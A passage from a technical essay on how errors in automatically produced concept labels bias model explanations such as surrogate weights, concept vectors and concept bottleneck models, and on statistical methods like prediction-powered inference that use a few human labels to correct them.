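Labelling errors can make an effect look larger as well as smaller, so a positive finding is not necessarily safe. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, call the belief that these errors can only make an effect look smaller a widespread misconception. The belief is correct for random errors in a linear model with a single predictor. But a surrogate usually has many concepts as predictors, and errors in the labels of one can change the weight of another.

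Suppose the explained model's score depends only on stoves, $y = \beta s$, where $s$ measures how prominent the stove is and has a variance of 1. The sink measure $k$, also with a variance of 1, has a correlation of 0.8 with $s$ because sinks and stoves usually occur together. The labeller measures sinks perfectly but stoves with random noise $u$, so the labelled stove value is $w = s + u$. Reliability is the share of the variance of $w$ that comes from $s$. If reliability is 0.5, $u$ also has a variance of 1, and $w$ has a variance of 2.

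A linear surrogate chooses the weights $b_w$ and $b_k$ that best predict $y$. Least squares requires the predictions to have the same covariance with each label as the true score has, which gives two equations:

$$2\,b_w + 0.8\,b_k = \beta, \qquad 0.8\,b_w + b_k = 0.8\,\beta$$

The second equation gives $b_k = 0.8(\beta - b_w)$. Substituting this into the first gives

$$1.36\, b_w = 0.36\,\beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_w \approx 0.26\,\beta, \qquad b_k \approx 0.59\,\beta$$

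The explanation therefore gives the sink, which the model ignores, more than twice the weight of the stove. The reason is that the surrogate needs the stove label only for what the sink does not already predict. That part of $s$ has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, compared with 1 for the noise. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes this general rule: the weight shrinks by the ratio of true variance to total variance, after conditioning on the other predictors. With a correlation of $\rho$ and a reliability of $r$,

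$$b_w = \beta\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1/r - \rho^2}, \qquad b_k = \rho\,(\beta - b_w)$$

| Reliability of the stove label | Weights if the correlation is 0.3 (stove / sink) | Weights if the correlation is 0.8 (stove / sink) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 / 0.10 | 0.46 / 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 / 0.16 | 0.26 / 0.59 |

Errors in yes-or-no labels have a similar effect. If half the photographs have a stove, half have a sink, and the labeller gets 15% of the stove labels wrong at random, the weights are about 0.37 for the stove and 0.59 for the sink. So labels that are 85% correct can still lead the explanation to rank the wrong concept first.

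This is hard to detect from fidelity, because the surrogate with the noisy stove label still explains 74% of the variance in the score, which many analysts would find acceptable. The error can even reverse the sign of a weight. If the true weight for sinks were −0.3$\beta$, the surrogate's weight would be +0.29$\beta$.

These formulas apply to linear surrogates. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, there is no exact formula for the shrinkage, but the linear rule approximates it when effects are modest or errors are small. In practice the effect is similar: concepts that are easy to label tend to receive weight that belongs to related concepts that are hard to label. A surrogate might give more weight to "sky" or "floor" than to small kitchen appliances because a segmentation network finds sky and floor more reliably.

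### Shortened and turned concept vectors

A concept activation vector can be more robust to random errors than a surrogate's weights, because only its direction matters. The simplest way to compute one is to subtract the average activation of pictures without the concept, $\mu_0$, from the average of those with it, $\mu_1$. Suppose the two sets are equally large and each label has the same probability $p$ of being flipped. The marked set then contains a share $p$ of pictures without the concept, and the unmarked set a share $p$ of pictures with it. The expected difference is

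$$\big[(1-p)\mu_1 + p\mu_0\big] - \big[p\mu_1 + (1-p)\mu_0\big] = (1-2p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Flipping 20% of the labels shortens the vector to 60% of its original length but does not change its direction. TCAV scales every vector to a length of 1, so on average these errors do not change the vector it uses.

Labelling errors make a vector fitted on a small sample less accurate, because flipping labels shortens the true difference but not the sampling noise. Suppose that with correct labels the noise is half as long as the true difference and at a right angle to it, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.89 between the fitted vector and the true direction. If the noise stays the same, the similarity falls to 0.77 with 20% of labels flipped and to 0.37 with 40%. Thirty pictures chosen by a detector may therefore be too few, even if thirty checked by a person would be enough.

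Kim and colleagues trained a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages, which gives weaker guarantees against random labelling errors. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) discusses an earlier proof that randomly flipping labels at any rate above zero can reduce common linear classifiers, including logistic regression, to guessing. The proof uses a specially constructed dataset, so it does not show that ordinary concept vectors fail this way. The paper also shows that the difference between averages is robust to such flips, and that a strong penalty on large weights (regularisation) pushes most standard linear classifiers towards the same solution. An analyst who suspects random errors can therefore subtract averages or increase the penalty.

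Systematic errors turn the vector. Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures marked "stove" actually show dishwashers, whose average activation is $\mu_d$, and the unmarked set is clean. The vector becomes

$$(1-q)(\mu_1 - \mu_0) + q(\mu_d - \mu_0)$$

If the stove and dishwasher directions are at right angles and equally long, and 30% of the pictures marked as stoves show dishwashers, the vector turns 23 degrees towards the dishwasher direction. Adding more pictures from the same labeller would reduce random noise but leave this angle unchanged.

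TCAV can exaggerate even a small change in a concept vector's direction because it counts only the sign of each derivative. If a classifier responds to dishwashers but ignores stoves, its score rises along the dishwasher direction, and so also rises slightly along any vector that leans that way. If 5% of the examples labelled "stove" were dishwashers and there were no sampling noise, the TCAV score for "stove" would be 1, the maximum.

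### Errors related to the model's output

The weakening formula fails when labelling errors are differential, meaning that they depend on the explained model's output even among inputs with the same true label. This can happen when the labeller and the model rely on the same shortcut, such as the presence of cabinets.

In this version of the kitchen example, the classifier ignores stoves. It gives a score of 0.60 to photographs with cabinets and 0.10 to the rest, and stoves are equally common in both groups. The labeller finds 90% of the stoves in each group, but it wrongly marks a stove in 30% of the stoveless photographs with cabinets and in 2% of the stoveless photographs without cabinets.

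| Photographs | Kitchen score | With a stove (marked) | Without a stove (marked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cabinets | 0.60 | 100 (90) | 1,900 (570) |
| Without cabinets | 0.10 | 400 (360) | 7,600 (152) |

The 1,172 marked photographs have an average score of 0.38 and the others 0.18, so the analyst measures an effect of 0.21 where the true effect is zero. This labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 92.4%, slightly better than the labeller whose errors reduced a real effect of 0.40 to a measured 0.13. Someone who knew only the two labellers' accuracy and the measured effects would trust the false effect more than the real one.

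If stoves did add 0.40 to the score, the same labeller would give a measured effect of 0.36, which is close only because the inflation from cabinets happens to offset most of the weakening. If the labeller made no false marks in photographs without cabinets, its specificity would rise to 94% and the measured effect would go from below the true value to above it, at 0.42.

An analyst can detect the problem by checking a sample of photographs by hand. In this example, photographs without a stove score 0.49 on average if they were wrongly marked as having one and 0.18 if they were correctly left unmarked. If the error were non-differential, the two averages would differ only by chance.

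TeBlunthuis and colleagues found errors of this kind in real data. They compared Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, with human labels for 448,000 comments on news sites. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly labelled comments toxic more often when the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. The correlation between these mentions and the errors was only 0.12, but when the researchers used Perspective's labels to study what predicts toxicity, they found a small negative effect of "likes" that did not appear with human labels. When they instead used toxicity as a predictor, as a surrogate does with concepts, their estimate of the direct relationship between likes and mentions of identity was wrong.

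Reporting a labeller's accuracy does not prevent such mistakes. In a review of 48 studies that used text classifiers, TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that 85% reported measures such as precision, but only one corrected its results for misclassification.

Differential error is a particular risk when the labeller and the explained model share training data or components. If a classifier uses CLIP's image encoder and CLIP also supplies the concept labels, both will often make errors on the same pictures. Labels that depend on the picture's class carry the same risk.

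### Flipped labels in bottleneck models

The derivations above treat one or two concepts at a time. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the effect of labelling errors in models with about a hundred. They used the CUB bird photographs, with 112 concepts, and AwA2, a set of 37,322 animal pictures with 85 concepts and 50 classes. Before training, they flipped each concept label in the training data independently with a fixed probability. They also tested errors in the class labels, but flipping the concept labels alone did almost as much damage as corrupting both.

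| Labels flipped | CUB: species right | CUB: concepts right | CUB: species right after correcting every concept | AwA2: animals right | AwA2: concepts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 98.4% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 95.7% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 89.4% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

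On CUB, flipping 40% of the labels almost destroyed the model's ability to recognise species, although concept accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%. This happened partly because errors add up over 112 concepts. The number of wrong concepts per picture rose from about four to about 16.

The accuracy loss was also concentrated in the concepts that mattered most. Park and colleagues call a concept susceptible if it loses more accuracy than average when labels are wrong, and about 23% of concepts were susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted susceptible concepts correctly 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible.

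Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise obscures rare ones. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a network that has learned little from noisy labels may predict "absent" almost every time. Because any one species lacks most of the 112 concepts, average concept accuracy would stay high even though the network missed most of the features a bird does have, which are needed to identify its species.

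The model's explanations changed as well. For Le Conte's sparrow, the most influential concepts in the model trained on clean labels included white upperparts and a grey back. Flipping 20% of the labels mostly preserved their order. At 40%, their weights shrank sharply, irrelevant concepts gained large weights, and "orange upper tail" received a negative one. The first derivation predicts the shrinking. The new weights could come from the model assigning weight to the wrong one of several correlated concepts, but with only about 30 training photographs per species, some are probably noise.

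Correcting the predicted concepts when the model is in use does not fully repair the damage from labelling errors, because the final classifier has also learned from bad labels. Even when Park and colleagues replaced all 112 concept predictions with the true values, the model trained with 40% flipped labels recognised only 53.1% of the birds. Models trained on noisy labels were also more easily misled when a simulated user entered a wrong correction.

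These models used independent training. Jointly trained models classified images much more accurately but predicted concepts much less accurately. With 40% of labels flipped on CUB, the joint model recognised 50.1% of the birds, but only 57.3% of its concept predictions were right. On AwA2, it still classified 81.7% of the animals correctly, with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. Such a model remains useful for classification because it relies on leakage, but its explanations are barely better than guesses.

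### Remedies for noisy training labels

Park and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, searches at each training step for the small change in the network's weights that would most increase the training loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that point. This favours solutions that do not depend on exact weight values and makes it harder for the network to memorise individual wrong labels.

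The gains on CUB were modest. Species accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. Accuracy on susceptible concepts rose by about four percentage points at both noise levels. The method raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, about as much as with 10% to 30% of labels flipped (3.9 to 5.2 points). Much of its benefit may therefore have little to do with labelling errors. With 30% of labels flipped, an alternative loss function designed for noisy labels did about as well, reaching 27.0% species accuracy compared with the method's 26.6%.

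The second remedy asks a person to correct the concepts about which the model is least certain. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability of $\hat{c}_i$, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(\hat{c}_i) = -\hat{c}_i \log \hat{c}_i - (1-\hat{c}_i)\log(1-\hat{c}_i)$$

which is highest at 0.5. This worked well when the noise was moderate. With 20% of labels flipped and ordinary training, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, compared with 62.1% for ten random ones. Combined with sharpness-aware minimisation, it reached 85.1%. At 40% the combination reached only 12.4%. The corrections came from the dataset, so these results assume a user who is always right, and they require ten human judgements for every new picture.

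*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preference optimisation, a family of methods that train a model to favour one answer over another. In tests with randomly flipped labels, bottleneck models trained this way preserved their concepts better than those trained with the usual loss. Even with 40% of labels flipped, they could outperform more complex models trained the usual way.

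### Random flips and real errors

All these experiments rely mainly on independent flips, which are easy to study but unlike most labelling errors. Flipping 40% of the labels for a concept that appears in 5% of pictures would mark 41% of the pictures as containing it, and only about 7% of those marks would be correct. Few teams would use such a labeller. Real errors also tend to repeat, so a detector that mistakes one dishwasher for a stove will probably do so again.

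Independent flips overstate the problem in one respect. CUB's labels are the same for every photograph of a species, so if the species labels were right, another majority vote within each species would undo almost all the damage from 20% random flips. The vote would not remove errors that many labellers share, which independent flips do not produce. AwA2 may also have been more robust because it has over 700 pictures per class, so random errors average out.

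Park and colleagues tested more realistic patterns of labelling error. In one, they corrupted labels within groups of similar concepts, such as wing colours. In another, an error in one concept also affected the next concept in the list. At high error rates, both patterns lowered concept accuracy slightly more than independent flips did, but the results were otherwise similar. They also tested a case in which concept labels were wrong only when the class label was wrong too, and uncertainty still helped to identify susceptible concepts. None of these patterns includes a labeller that shares the model's shortcuts.

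In the most informative test, ChatGPT applied the 112 concepts to each species. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time, though this figure probably leaves out concepts that both marked as absent, which would make agreement much higher. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still recognised 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for one trained on human labels. Randomly flipping 10% of the human labels reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as using ChatGPT's labels did.

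The likely reason is that ChatGPT's labels were consistent. Every photograph of a species received the same set, so the network could use them to identify the species even where they were wrong. If ChatGPT had listed a brown back for a grey bird, the model could learn to report "brown back" for that bird and still name it correctly. Such systematic errors make the explanation false without reducing accuracy, whereas random flips reduce accuracy because they make the labels inconsistent. Experiments with random flips may therefore overstate how much labelling errors harm a model's answers and understate how easily its explanations can be wrong without anyone noticing.

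### Wrong conclusions from machine-labelled text

The largest test of how real labelling errors affect conclusions comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than other tweets to present content moderation as a problem. Explaining a model with a surrogate, or by comparing the texts it accepts and rejects, raises the same kind of question, but the model's output defines the groups.

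For each hypothesis, the result based on a model's labels was compared with the result based on human labels. A false positive is a statistically significant difference that appears only with the model's labels, and a miss is one that appears only with the human labels. In a reversal, the model's labels give a significant difference in the opposite direction from the human labels. The overall risk is the average of the false positive rate and the combined rate of misses and reversals, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally.

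| Labels | Overall risk | False positives | Misses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random labels | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The false positives are the strongest sign that the errors were not random. Random labels produced false positives in 8% of cases, close to the 5% that the significance test allows, but GPT-4o's labels produced them in 26%. Differential error would cause this. For example, the name "Trump" might itself affect how a model labels the way a tweet presents an issue. Such effects are plausible because about half the hypotheses compared texts with and without a keyword.

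Accurate labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. A statistical model of the errors explained only 15% of their variation, and the F1 score accounted for 7.7% of that explained part. In one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed perfectly. Even when a language model's labels led to the right effect, the estimated size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. Only 2.7% of the effects correctly identified with GPT-4o's labels were within 10% of the size measured with human labels.

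These rates depend on treating the human result as correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but when the human labels give a p-value just above the significance threshold, the effect may still be real. False positives were most common in these cases, at nearly 70%, and a second group of human annotators would probably reverse some of those results too. Errors remained common far from the threshold, so borderline cases cannot explain all of them.

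All 18 models predate 2026, and newer ones may do better. Within the study, increasing model size had diminishing returns. In the Llama family, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowered the risk by 13.6 percentage points, while going from 8 to 70 billion lowered it by 5.

An analyst can also change the result by choosing a different labeller. By choosing among the 18 models and a few wordings of the instructions, Baumann and colleagues could find a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed none, and could reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. With only the seven best models, they could still produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases. Someone who tries several labellers and keeps the one that gives the clearest explanation could make the same mistake unintentionally. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the models and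 instructions in advance and reporting the results from every combination.

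## Correcting many automatic labels with a few human ones

An analyst who doubts an automatic labeller can keep it and use a few hundred human labels to find out how its errors distort an explanation. This is often enough to remove most of the distortion. For methods that need a correct label on every input, the analyst can also use the same human labels to train a better labeller.

### Auditing the labeller

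If labelling errors are unrelated to the explained model's output, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by PPV + NPV − 1. An analyst who knows this factor can divide by it. In the kitchen example, the labeller with 90% sensitivity and specificity marked 1,400 photographs, left 8,600 unmarked, and produced a measured effect of 0.13. People now look at a random sample from each group. If they find stoves in 32% of the marked photographs and 0.6% of the unmarked ones, then

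$$\delta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\delta_{\text{measured}}}{\text{PPV} + \text{NPV} - 1} = \frac{0.126}{0.321 + 0.994 - 1} \approx 0.40$$

The size of the sample depends on the margin of error $m$ that the analyst accepts for the PPV. For a margin of five percentage points,

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times \text{PPV}\,(1 - \text{PPV})}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.218}{0.0025} \approx 335$$

At 0.48 cents per judgement, these labels cost 1.61 dollars. The unmarked group needs fewer labels, because 200 are enough to estimate the negative predictive value (NPV) to within about one percentage point.

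With a five-point margin on the PPV, the corrected effect could be anywhere from 0.35 (at a PPV of 0.37) to 0.48 (at a PPV of 0.27). Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or about 1,340, so people might as well check all 1,400 marked photographs for 6.72 dollars. After they remove the false marks, the only remaining errors are 50 missed stoves among 9,550 unmarked photographs, and a plain comparison of the two groups gives an effect of 0.398 without correction. Checking every mark works well for rare concepts, but for a concept that appears in half the photographs, it would mean checking thousands of marks that are mostly right.

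Dividing also assumes that the auditors are right. In the survey by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants who checked eight concepts at a time found 71.7% of those present. Auditors who found only that share of the stoves would estimate a PPV of 0.23, and the "corrected" effect would be 0.56.

The division fails when errors are differential. In the earlier example of a classifier that ignores stoves, the labeller marked stoves where there were only cabinets, and the analyst measured an effect of 0.21. An audit of that labeller gives a PPV of 0.384 and an NPV of 0.994. Dividing by 0.378 raises the false effect from 0.21 to 0.54. Checking every mark would have worked here too, because the stoves this labeller misses are few and unrelated to the score. Both groups would then average 0.20.

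### Prediction-powered inference

A safer correction measures how far the labelling errors shift the final estimate, instead of deriving the shift from error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the simplest estimate, an average. Suppose the analyst wants the share of photographs that contain a stove. People label a random sample of $n$ photographs, and $N$ others have only automatic labels. If $f(x)$ is the automatic label and $Y$ the human one, the estimate is

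$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the share of the $N$ photographs that the labeller marks. The second, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, is the amount by which the labeller overstates the share in the human-labelled sample. If it marks 70 of the 500 photographs in the sample and people find stoves in only 25, it overstates the share by nine percentage points. If it also marks 14% of the $N$ photographs, the corrected estimate is 5%. Because the sample is random, the labeller should overstate the share by the same amount in the other photographs, apart from chance, whatever causes its errors. This does not hold if the labeller was trained on the sample, because it would then make unusually few errors there.

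The 95% confidence interval shows when the automatic labels are worth having:

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

With human labels alone, the expression under the root would be $\sigma^2_Y/n$. When $N$ is large, the automatic labels therefore help only if their errors vary less than the human labels do. For a rare concept, the errors can vary more than the human labels even when the automatic labeller is right 90% of the time. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter $\lambda$ that multiplies the automatic labels in both terms, so that $\lambda = 0$ uses human labels alone and $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above. For yes-or-no labels and a large $N$, the best $\lambda$ for an average is PPV + NPV − 1, the same factor as in the audit.

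The table gives the margin of error for the share of stoves, with 500 human labels and 9,500 automatic ones.

| Labels used | Margin with $\lambda = 1$ | Margin with the best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| With a labeller of 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | ±2.7 points | ±1.7 points |
| With a labeller of 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | ±1.1 points | ±1.1 points |

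Even with the best $\lambda$, using the weaker labeller helps only about as much as collecting a third more human labels, while using the better one helps more than tripling the number of human labels would.

### Design-based supervised learning

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, apply the same idea to each input separately. Let $g$ be a prediction of the human label, based on the automatic label and anything else known about the input. Let $R$ be 1 if a person labelled the input and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi$ be the probability with which the analyst selected it for human labelling. The corrected label is

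$$\tilde{Y} = g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - g)$$

Suppose the automatic labeller wrongly marks a stove in 20 photographs, and the analyst sends each photograph to a person with probability 1/20. On average, a person checks one of the 20. That photograph gets the label 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and the other 19 keep the label 1. The labels sum to zero, the correct number of stoves. The individual labels are absurd, but averages and regressions computed from them are right in large samples.

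The argument holds whatever errors the labeller makes, including differential ones. But the analyst must know $\pi$ for every input, and $\pi$ must never be zero. The analyst can therefore check suspicious photographs more often than others, but cannot check only those or only the first 500 in the folder.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, automatic labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also used 100 human labels and automatic labels from an older language model, Flan-UL2, to estimate how common various categories were in collections of about 500 texts. The table gives the typical error in percentage points.

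| Task (accuracy of the automatic labels) | Automatic labels alone | Human labels alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation (77.6%) | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion (70.3%) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity (56.6%) | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Hate speech (35.9%) | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

For misinformation, combining the labels helped about as much as adding 35% more human labels. For toxicity and hate speech, the gain was equivalent to only about 5% more, which hardly justifies the extra work. Automatic labels alone did best on emotions, but even there their 95% intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time. Without human labels, an analyst could not have known that the automatic labels were more reliable for emotions than for the other tasks.

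The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) also conclude, in *Large Language Models*, that a valid estimate has to combine a language model's labels with validation data. In an earlier version (2024), they advise researchers who cannot collect such data not to use a language model for measurement.

### Correcting a surrogate's weights

Egami and colleagues correct labels that serve as the outcome of a regression. This suits questions such as whether stoves are more common in the photographs that a model calls kitchens. In a surrogate, the concept labels are the predictors, and Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, cover that case with an estimator called Predict-Then-Debias. The analyst fits the surrogate three times: on the large set with automatic labels ($\hat\gamma^{\circ}$), on the human-labelled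 sample with its human labels ($\hat\theta^{\bullet}$), and on that same sample with its automatic labels ($\hat\gamma^{\bullet}$). The corrected weights are

$$\hat\theta = \hat\gamma^{\circ} + \big(\hat\theta^{\bullet} - \hat\gamma^{\bullet}\big)$$

In the earlier example with noisy stove labels and perfect sink labels, the automatic labels gave the stove a weight of 0.26 and the sink 0.59, but the true weights were 1 and 0. The small human-labelled sample would show the same errors, apart from sampling noise, so the correction adds 0.74 to the stove's weight and subtracts 0.59 from the sink's. In the cabinet example, it subtracts the whole false effect of 0.21. The method also tolerates auditors who overlook some stoves. If they find only 71.7% of them, at random, the result tends towards 0.39, whereas division gave 0.56.

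Kluger and colleagues obtain a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They draw new datasets from the original one with replacement, repeat the calculation on each, and take the range covered by the middle 95% of the results. They prove that, for large samples and with a tuning parameter like the one in *PPI++*, the interval is valid however bad the automatic labels are and no wider than one from human labels alone. Older corrections for measurement error, such as regression calibration, still require non-differential errors.

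One test of the Predict-Then-Debias estimator used a regression of house prices on income, road density and night-time brightness. Satellite images supplied predictions of brightness and road density for 38,500 places, and 1,500 others had true measurements. Over 10,000 simulations, estimates from the predictions alone consistently overstated the weight of brightness. Estimates from the 1,500 measurements alone were right on average but varied so much that some were further off than the biased ones. Predict-Then-Debias, which uses both sources, was nearly unbiased and varied less than the estimates from measurements alone.

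The choice of sample matters a good deal for rare concepts. Among 500 random photographs, about 25 contain a stove. If people instead label 250 photographs automatically marked as containing a stove and 250 unmarked ones, they find about 82 with stoves. Each marked photograph in this sample represents 5.6 photographs and each unmarked one represents 34.4, so the analyst has to weight them accordingly. The weighted sample estimates the average score of photographs with stoves about as precisely as 59 randomly chosen photographs with stoves would. Kluger and colleagues extend their bootstrap to such samples.

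Sometimes the same few human labels must both train the labeller and correct it. Splitting them into two sets, one for each task, is valid but wasteful. An alternative is to divide the human-labelled inputs into, say, five parts and label each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no model labels an input it was trained on. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) found that reusing the labels gave more statistical power and more stable intervals than setting some aside for training.

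### Spreading human labels through an embedding space

These corrections fix averages and weights but leave individual labels unchanged, and a concept bottleneck model needs a usable score for every picture. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole and colleagues use a small number of human labels to predict the rest. Their method, VH-CBM (vision-plus-human-guided concept bottleneck model), uses a vision-language model's embeddings, in which similar pictures lie close together, but not its predictions about whether a picture shows a stove.

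A Gaussian process then spreads the labels. This is a statistical model that predicts a value at any point from the values at known points, and also reports how uncertain the prediction is. The similarity of two pictures with embeddings $z_a$ and $z_b$ is

$$K(z_a, z_b) = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z_a - z_b \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns the scale $\alpha$ and the length $\rho$ from the labelled pictures. At a distance of $\rho$, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is 1%. A picture surrounded by labelled stoves therefore gets a high and fairly certain stove score, while one far from any labelled picture gets a score near the average, with high uncertainty. A linear classifier learns to predict the answer from these concept scores.

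Debole and colleagues gave the method as many concept labels as 340 fully labelled pictures would provide. They tested it with embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, a vision model trained without text. The table compares the method's concept F1 scores with those of standard bottleneck models and the best of three purely automatic models. Derma is a set of skin pictures.

| Dataset (share of training pictures labelled) | Best automatic model | Standard, 340 pictures | VH-CBM, CLIP | VH-CBM, DINOv3 | Standard, all labels |
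|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d (0.71%) | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA (1.4%) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Derma (4.8%) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB (7.0%) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The gain is largest on the artificial shapes, where CLIP's own labels were poor. Its embeddings evidently still encoded the colours and shapes, and a few correctly labelled examples were enough to find them. Labelling 340 CUB pictures for 112 concepts each takes 38,080 judgements, which would cost about $183 at the crowd rate. Labelling the whole training set would cost about $2,600.

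Some of these results are easier to achieve than they look. On CUB, 340 random photographs would include about 80% of the species, so a method that only groups birds by species could copy most of the species-wide labels. DINOv3's score of 0.89 is higher than the fully labelled model's partly because that model used a smaller, older network. On Derma, the seven "concepts" are diagnoses, and the task is to say whether the lesion is malignant, which follows almost directly from the diagnosis.

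A linear probe trained on the same embeddings with the same number of labels did as well as VH-CBM's Gaussian process on CelebA and Derma when both used DINOv3. VH-CBM had an advantage in this comparison because it could choose its labels, while the probe received labels for whole pictures picked at random. When both received random pictures, VH-CBM finished ahead in four of eight comparisons and about level in the others. A team could reasonably try the linear probe first, since it is simpler and much faster to fit.

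VH-CBM uses active learning to choose which labels to request from people. In each round, it draws 95 pictures and selects the concepts about which it is most uncertain, up to the number of labels needed to label 60 pictures fully. With CLIP embeddings, this raised the final F1 score by one to three points compared with random choice. With DINOv3, it lowered the score by two to four points on three datasets and made no difference on CUB. The uncertainty estimates may be more useful as a warning to users, because VH-CBM's concept probabilities matched the actual frequencies much better than those of the other bottleneck models.

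The "expert" labels in the experiments were the datasets' existing annotations, and no expert took part. Debole and colleagues also tuned all the models on validation sets with concept labels, 1,200 pictures for CUB and 5,000 for CelebA. A team with only 340 labelled pictures would have to tune on some of those.

### Training that tolerates wrong labels

A training method can also limit the harm from wrong labels without finding them, as the sharpness-aware training that Park and colleagues tested does. The preference-based loss in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* treats a recorded label only as better than the model's own guess, which need not mean that it is right. Let $p$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded label. The usual loss pushes the model towards that label with a strength of $1 - p$. Under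 the new loss, the model first draws a guess from its own prediction, and training changes the model only if the guess differs from the record. This happens with probability $1 - p$, so the average push is

$$(1-p) \times (1-p) = (1-p)^2$$

At $p = 0.9$, the new loss reduces the push from 0.1 to 0.01, so the model is only weakly pushed towards certainty. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong in a group of pictures that the model cannot tell apart. The model settles at a probability of 0.80 for the majority label with the usual loss, and 0.67 with the new one. Both probabilities favour the correct label, but the new loss leaves the model less certain.

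The paper proves that wrong labels disturb the training updates less under the new loss. The experiments are better evidence, because the proof relies on the new updates always being smaller, and halving the usual loss would also meet that condition. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers changed CUB labels within groups of related concepts, for example from red wings to brown. The concept score is the area under the ROC curve.

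| Concept groups changed | Species right, usual loss | Species right, new loss | Concept score, usual loss | Concept score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 74.1% | 79.6% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 71.9% | 79.3% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 68.1% | 78.4% | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 68.2% | 78.0% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

About half of the ten-point advantage at 40% already existed with unaltered labels. With the new loss, species accuracy fell by only two points, but the concept score dropped from 0.95 to 0.70. These models learned concepts and answers jointly, so leakage probably kept the answers right. In another test, the researchers flipped labels more often where CUB's annotators had been less certain, from 10% of the most certain labels to 40% of the least certain. The new loss raised species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and the concept score from 0.88 to 0.91.

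It adds about 5% to training time, so there is little reason not to try it. But all these errors were random. If a labeller labelled every dishwasher as a stove, the model would still learn that dishwashers are stoves.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a team wants to explain the kitchen classifier's scores on 10,000 photographs with 32 concepts, all of which a vision-language model has already labelled. Doing everything by hand would take 320,000 judgements and cost about 1,540 dollars. The team can pay for 20,000. With invented but plausible numbers, it could divide them like this:

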